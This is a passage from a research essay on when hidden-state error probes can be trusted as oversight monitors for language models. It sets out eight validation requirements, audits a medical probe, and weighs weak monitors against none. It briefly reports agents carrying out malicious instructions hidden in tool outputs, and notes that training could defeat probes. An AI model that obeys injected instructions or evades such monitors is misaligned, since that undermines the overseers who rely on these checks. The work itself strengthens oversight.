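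## Standards a probe should meet before it is trusted for oversight

The medical checklists cover clinical prediction models, so an overseer has to adapt them to error probes. The closest published standard for probes is in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), which separates three claims that a probe study can support. The weakest is that hidden states contain information about the target. The second is that a probe improves on predictors that use only the visible text. The strongest is that the probe works as an alarm, with a fixed threshold and an acceptable rate of false alarms on new cases.

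Gao applied this standard to four monitoring tasks, such as predicting whether an AI agent would carry out a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. The main probes had AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.94. The results supported the second claim on two tasks and the third on none.

The eight requirements in the table combine this standard and medical guidance with inferences from the ways in which probes have failed.

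| Requirement | Failure it guards against | What counts as passing | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A stated use | Relying on the probe in conditions nobody tested | An outsider can tell which answers the evidence covers | Published |
| 2. Whole untouched datasets | A probe that works only on the data that shaped it | Results on at least five datasets, covering every task family in the stated use | Separation published, number inferred |
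| 3. A gain over baselines | A probe that adds nothing to the text or to the model's confidence | A gain on every dataset, with an average gain clearly above zero | Baselines published, rule for each dataset inferred |
| 4. Results within datasets | A probe that only recognises the dataset | AUROC above chance within each dataset, with the lowest score reported | Inferred, though medicine asks for results by patient group |
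| 5. Enough errors | Success or failure by luck | 100 wrong and 100 right answers per dataset, or 200 of each for a calibration curve | Published in medicine |
| 6. Calibration and false alarms | A good ranking with a useless threshold | Predicted error rates and false alarms within limits set in advance | Published |
| 7. Retesting after changes | Evidence that describes an older model | The changed system passes requirements 3 to 6 again | Partly published, trigger inferred |
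| 8. Evidence from overseers | Accurate flags that don't improve decisions | Reviewers find more errors with the probe in the same time | Published in medicine |

### The stated use

Before any test, the overseer should write a description of the model version, the prompts, the tasks and the point at which the probe takes its reading. The description should also define what counts as an error, name the grader and specify what happens when the probe flags an answer. The test data have to match this description. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, likewise ask for test data that represent the population in which a model will be used.

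A probe should be tested at the point when it will be used, as a medical example shows. The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospitals that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) says the developer reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for an early version, but an outside test on 38,455 hospital stays found only 0.63. Another study found 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When that study left out predictions made after the first sign that doctors were planning treatment, the AUROC was 0.47. The model may have depended on traces of the doctors' own suspicions, which would make it useless for alerting them. Similarly, testing an error probe at the end of an answer does not show that it will work in a system that has to act before the model answers.

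The statement should also specify what happens if the evidence falls short. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes a "Validity Case", a document that ties each claim about an AI system to its evidence and its permitted uses. If the evidence falls short, the institution has to narrow the use, gather more evidence or withdraw the claim. For example, if a probe works on trivia but not on arithmetic, the overseer should remove arithmetic from the stated use.

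The proposal builds on voluntary guidance from the US standards institute NIST, which asks developers to demonstrate validity before deployment, and on the EU AI Act, which sets legal duties for high-risk systems.

### Untouched datasets, reported one by one

Collins and colleagues require test data to be separate from the data used for training, tuning and model selection. For a probe, selection includes the choice of layer, token position, number of entries and threshold. A researcher who tries many settings and keeps the one that does best on the test data will usually score above 0.5 even if the probe has no signal. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), an audit of probes that detect compliance, reports "selection floors" of 0.71 to 0.77 for its probe scores. With floors that high, a score of 0.75 is little evidence that a probe has any signal.

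The minimum of five datasets is a compromise. If a probe would fail on a share q of all datasets of a certain kind, it passes n of them in a row with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Passing all five therefore rules out only failure rates above 45%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out failure rates above 10% at the same confidence would require passing 29 datasets without a failure. Both figures assume that the datasets are a random sample of the overseer's tasks, which public benchmarks rarely are.

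Reporting results separately for each environment also shows where a probe's successes come from. In Gao's test on malicious instructions, the probes raised very few correct alarms at the strictest threshold, all in one of the benchmark's four simulated environments. The average detection rate therefore doesn't show whether the probes would protect the other three.

### A gain over the baselines

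Researchers should compare the probe with baselines that include the text's length, the model's output probabilities, and a predictor trained on the text's words, leaving out any that aren't available when the probe runs. They should train the baselines on the same data as the probe and test them on the same new datasets.

Overseers should measure the gain from adding hidden states at the threshold they plan to use, as well as in AUROC, because its size can depend heavily on the measure. In Gao's test on high-stakes conversations, adding hidden states to a word-based predictor raised the AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.957. With the threshold set for at most 5% false alarms, the share of high-stakes conversations detected rose from 38% to 64%. With a limit of 10%, it rose from 67% to 74%, a difference that could be due to chance.

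Proving a small gain requires a large sample. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, calculated how many cases a study needs to have an 80% chance of detecting that one test is better than another whose AUROC is 0.80. The table gives their results for continuous scores. The lower number applies when the two tests' scores are strongly correlated, and the higher number when they are weakly correlated.

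| True gain in AUROC | Positive cases needed, with as many negative ones |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 36 to 107 |
| 0.06 | 100 to 304 |
| 0.02 | 909 to 2,807 |

Adding hidden states to a predictor that already uses output probabilities usually raises AUROC by only a few hundredths. A dataset with 100 errors is often too small to establish such a gain, so under the third requirement the result has to be clear only for the average over all datasets.

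### How many errors a test needs

The precision of an AUROC depends mostly on the rarer kind of answer, which is usually the wrong ones. The standard formula comes from Hanley and McNeil, and *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of acute lung failure, gives a worked example. For an AUROC of A measured on n_w wrong and n_r right answers, the variance is

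[A(1 − A) + (n_w − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n_r − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n_w · n_r)

with Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A). Here Q₁ is the probability that two random wrong answers both outrank a random right one, and Q₂ is the probability that one wrong answer outranks two right ones.

A probe might score an AUROC of 0.70 on a test with 8 errors among 130 answers. Q₁ is then 0.538 and Q₂ is 0.576, so the variance is 11.01 / 976, or 0.0113. The standard error is the square root of this, 0.106. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of 0.70, from 0.49 to 0.91, so the probe could be no better than chance or it could be excellent.

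| Wrong answers | Right answers | 95% interval for an AUROC of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 122 | 0.49 to 0.91 |
| 8 | 10,000 | 0.50 to 0.90 |
| 50 | 150 | 0.61 to 0.79 |
| 100 | 300 | 0.64 to 0.76 |
| 200 | 600 | 0.66 to 0.74 |

Adding thousands of correct answers barely narrows the interval. A grader has to check about 2,000 answers to find 100 errors at an error rate of 5%.

The formula is only approximate when errors are very few. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) recommends a variant for planning studies. For the 8-error case, this variant gives a range of 0.51 to 0.89, which just excludes chance. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compares the Hanley formula with a method based on the actual scores in 40 datasets. The two agreed closely overall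 and differed most in the datasets with only 8 and 16 positive cases. A conclusion that depends on the choice of formula is too weak to act on.

The minimum of 100 errors comes from medicine. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) tested six published models on repeated samples of different sizes from a large set of patient records. They recommended at least 100 patients with the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) treat such rules as a starting point and prefer to calculate the number for each model and setting.

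Training a probe can require far fewer errors than testing it. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained some of their spam probes on a single spam email, but tested them on sets with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. A balanced test set measures AUROC efficiently, but an overseer then has to recalculate precision for the real error rate.

### Calibration and false alarms

Checking calibration takes more data than checking ranking. Riley and colleagues simulated 100 studies of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 100 patients, about 43 of whom had the outcome. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from 0% to about 30% across studies. In a simulation in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, 100 patients with the outcome were enough for a fairly precise AUROC, with an average interval 0.09 wide, but the interval for the calibration slope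 was 0.46 wide. This slope is 1 for a well-calibrated model and lower for one whose predictions are too extreme, so an interval that wide is too imprecise to distinguish good calibration from serious overconfidence.

The overseer should next fix a threshold on one set of graded answers and measure false alarms on another. A simple way to limit false alarms is to set the threshold at the highest score among m right answers. The chance that this threshold has a true false-alarm rate of 5% or more is at most 0.95ᵐ. That chance falls below 5% when m is 59, the minimum Gao gives for a 5% limit on false alarms. With the same confidence, a 1% limit takes 299 right answers.

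These answers have to be independent, so ten attempts at the same task count as one. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent cases, so the procedure correctly set no threshold.

A threshold set to limit false alarms is guaranteed to do so only if new cases resemble the ones used to set it. In Gao's test on malicious instructions, a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 10% produced 18.7% on the test cases. Chance would produce an excess that large only about once in 600 tests. A second probe in the same test had an AUROC of 0.92 on single attempts, but with its threshold set for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out a malicious instruction.

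False alarms also add up over a long task. If a probe has a false-alarm rate of p at each of n independent steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 5% rate and ten steps, that chance is about 40%. An overseer who reviews whole tasks should therefore set the false-alarm limit per task.

The share of errors a probe catches should also be reported with a confidence interval. Whittle and colleagues suggest that intervals for measures like this be at most 10 percentage points wide. Under their formula, a probe that catches 80% of errors must be tested on about 246 errors to reach that width. With 100 errors, the interval would run from 72% to 88%, which may be good enough for a first decision.

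### Retesting and evidence from reviewers

An error probe needs a new test after any change to the model, the system prompt, the position the probe reads from, or the questions the model typically gets, because each can shift the probe's scores within a day. Retesting at regular intervals, as hospitals can do with medical models, is therefore not enough.

A change that works with one model may not be safe with another. Bhandari and colleagues trained probes on an added "True" or "False", then applied them at the end of the answer, without the added word. The neural-network probe for Gemma still worked well above chance, but this did not hold for all the models they tested.

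After each change, the overseer should grade new answers to a fixed set of questions and repeat the tests.

The last requirement is to show that the probe helps the people who use it. Gao cites a model that judged an agent's work with an AUROC of 0.94, yet acting on its judgements lowered the agent's success rate. Medicine has separate reporting guidelines for this kind of testing, including DECIDE-AI for early clinical use and CONSORT-AI for randomized trials.

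A comparable test for a probe would give reviewers a fixed amount of time and randomly assign each batch of answers to be shown with the probe's flags, with flags based on the model's output probabilities, or with no flags. The researchers would count the errors reviewers found and the correct answers they rejected. If reviewers find 40% of errors without help and 50% with the probe, the test would need about 390 wrong answers per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. None of the error-probe studies described so far includes such a test.

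### An audit of one medical probe

The study by Jafar and colleagues is a good test case because it reports its methods and results in unusual detail. The audit covers their medical probe for Gemma-3-4B, which was trained on pooled data, uses 250 entries chosen by Stable F, and had an average AUROC of 0.689 on held-out collections.

| Requirement | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stated use | Partly met | The model version, prompts and reading point are fixed, but not the action or threshold |
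| 2. Untouched datasets | Partly met | Nine collections, each held out in turn, but medical results guided the choice of 250 entries |
| 3. Gain over baselines | Not met | The probe loses to a word-based predictor on two collections, and there is no confidence baseline |
| 4. Results within datasets | Partly met | Every collection has its own score, but several scores are compatible with chance |
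| 5. Enough errors | Not met | No collection has both 100 wrong and 100 right test answers |
| 6. Calibration and false alarms | Not met | The study measures ranking only for this probe |
| 7. Retesting | Not tested | One model version and one medical prompt |
| 8. Evidence from overseers | Not tested | No reviewers took part |

On the first requirement, Jafar and colleagues suggest that a flag could trigger a document search or human review, but they don't specify how many flags a clinic could handle. It is also uncertain which answers were errors, because a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, another fairly small model, graded the medical answers and no clinician checked the grades. Some of the probe's apparent mistakes may therefore be grading mistakes.

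On the second, they tried 50, 100 and 250 entries on medical data before choosing 250, so the medical collections were not fully held out. The reading-comprehension datasets are a cleaner test of that choice because they played no part in it. Stable F also has the highest medical test score of several ranking methods, so its 0.689 is slightly optimistic.

The probe's average lead of about 0.11 over a word-based predictor is clearly above zero, but it varied widely between collections. The lead was largest, at 0.18 to 0.32, on three collections with 30 to 42 errors each. The probe led by only about 0.02 on the two exam-based collections and trailed by 0.07 on AskD-English, a set of patient-forum questions. Jafar and colleagues did not store the model's output probabilities, so adding a confidence baseline would require running the model again. This probe runs before the model answers, when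 there is no answer confidence to measure, but an overseer choosing between a flag before the answer and one after it would still need the comparison.

The most serious gap is the small number of errors, with fewer than 20 in four of the nine test sets. On the consultation site iCliniq, the probe's AUROC of 0.82 is based on eight errors, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.64 to 1.00. On HealthCareMagic, a similar site, the AUROC was 0.57 with 19 errors, and the interval runs from about 0.43 to 0.72. At the study's error rates, getting 100 wrong and 100 right answers from every collection would take about 6,900 graded test answers, while Jafar and colleagues had 1,170.

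In a related experiment, an earlier version of the probe assigned an error probability above 0.75 to 19% of the right answers, and a version designed to reduce such mistakes still did so for 18%. If these rates held in a collection where 6% of answers are wrong, about three in four flags at that level would be false alarms, even if the probe flagged every error.

The probe therefore doesn't fully meet any of the eight requirements. Jafar and colleagues don't claim that it does, and they warn against using such probes as autonomous safety filters in clinics. Their study does support Gao's weakest claim, that the hidden states contain some information about upcoming errors. It also supports a limited version of the second claim, because the probe beat the word-based predictor on average.

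### Where the medical analogy fails

An error probe that works on ten datasets may still fail on an eleventh. An error is only a mismatch between an answer and a reference, and a forgotten date may have little in common with a slip in arithmetic. Pneumonia, by contrast, is much the same disease in every hospital, so a chest X-ray model that works in ten hospitals has probably learned something that will help in an eleventh. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports nearly orthogonal correctness directions for different types of task. Low cosines alone are weak evidence, but the failures of transfer between task families also suggest that errors differ between tasks.

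The second requirement counts task families as well as datasets because testing a trivia probe on ten more trivia datasets does not show whether it works on a different kind of task, such as arithmetic.

The contrast is not absolute, because diseases also depend on definitions. The hospitals in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues used different rules to label their images, and Yang and colleagues point out that doctors' judgements help determine which patients' records count as sepsis cases and when the sepsis is judged to have begun.

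Developers also replace language models within months, so a two-year trial would end after people had stopped using the model. A trial of that length can still be relevant for a hospital scanner, which may stay in use for years. An overseer of language models therefore has to automate the first seven requirements as far as possible. Overseers can't test reviewers with every new version, so they may have to rely on occasional studies of how people respond to flags of a given accuracy.

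Test data are easy to collect, which partly makes up for this. An overseer can ask a model thousands of new questions in a day, while a hospital has to wait for patients to fall ill. Overseers can therefore often collect several times the medical minimum of 100 errors. Researchers can also change one thing at a time, such as the prompt, which hospital data rarely allow.

Reliable grades for the model's answers are harder to get than questions, because expert graders are expensive and automatic graders make mistakes. Choosing hard questions to collect errors faster also changes the mix of errors, so at least one test set should be a random sample of real use.

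Developers may also, deliberately or not, train a model in ways that defeat the probe, and nothing closely similar happens with a disease.

### Whether a weak monitor is better than none

Someone could object that these standards are too strict for a tool that needs almost no extra compute. Gao found that recording the hidden states of a seven-billion-parameter model added no delay for single requests and 0.067% for batches of eight. If nobody checks most answers, even a weak probe might help.

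A probe with modest accuracy can often help when people can review only a small share of the answers. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers a day, 500 of them are wrong, and reviewers can check 300. If they choose at random, they will find about 15 errors. If they check the 300 answers that a probe with an AUROC of 0.70 rates most suspect, they will find about 57, assuming the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves with equal spread. That is nearly four times as many, but it leaves 443 errors undetected.

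This gain depends on the probe ranking the answers under review better than chance. With the same 300 reviews, an overseer using the medical probe that scored 0.357 on the reading dataset SearchQA would find about 4 errors, far fewer than by choosing answers at random. A signal close to chance can also do slight harm. Chapagai and colleagues took one network's findings at the training hospital and kept only the half whose saliency maps concentrated most on the chest. The share of false findings rose from 63.6% to 64.8%. An overseer therefore needs at least enough graded answers from each task to know that the ranking isn't reversed.

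Reviewers would also usually have another monitor if they didn't use the probe. If the model's output probabilities have an AUROC of 0.75 on the same answers, reviewers who use them will find about 76 errors instead of 57, without having to maintain a probe. The probe would then be worth adding only if reviewers found more than 76 errors by using both.

A weak monitor can also make people less careful. Suppose users who don't know of any monitor notice 40% of the errors, or 200 of the 500. After the overseer adds the probe, reviewers find 57 errors, leaving 443 for users to notice. If users trust the monitor and the share they notice falls from 40% to below 32%, people will catch fewer errors in total than before. An overseer can reduce this risk by not telling users that unflagged answers are safe, and by continuing to check some unflagged answers at random.

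A weak probe is less useful as a first filter for a stronger monitor, because errors that the probe misses never reach that monitor. A probe with an AUROC of 0.70 has to forward 54% of the right answers in order to forward 80% of the errors, so it saves less than half of the stronger monitor's work. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 would forward only 7% of the right answers to catch the same share of errors.

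A weak probe is therefore a reasonable way to decide which answers people check first, if it beats alternatives that need no extra work and everyone treats unflagged answers as unchecked. For that use, an overseer could accept a modest AUROC and skip the calibration tests, since only the order of the answers matters. If the system skips a check, releases an answer or takes an action because the probe did not flag a problem, the probe should meet all eight requirements, because every error it misses then gets less scrutiny than before.
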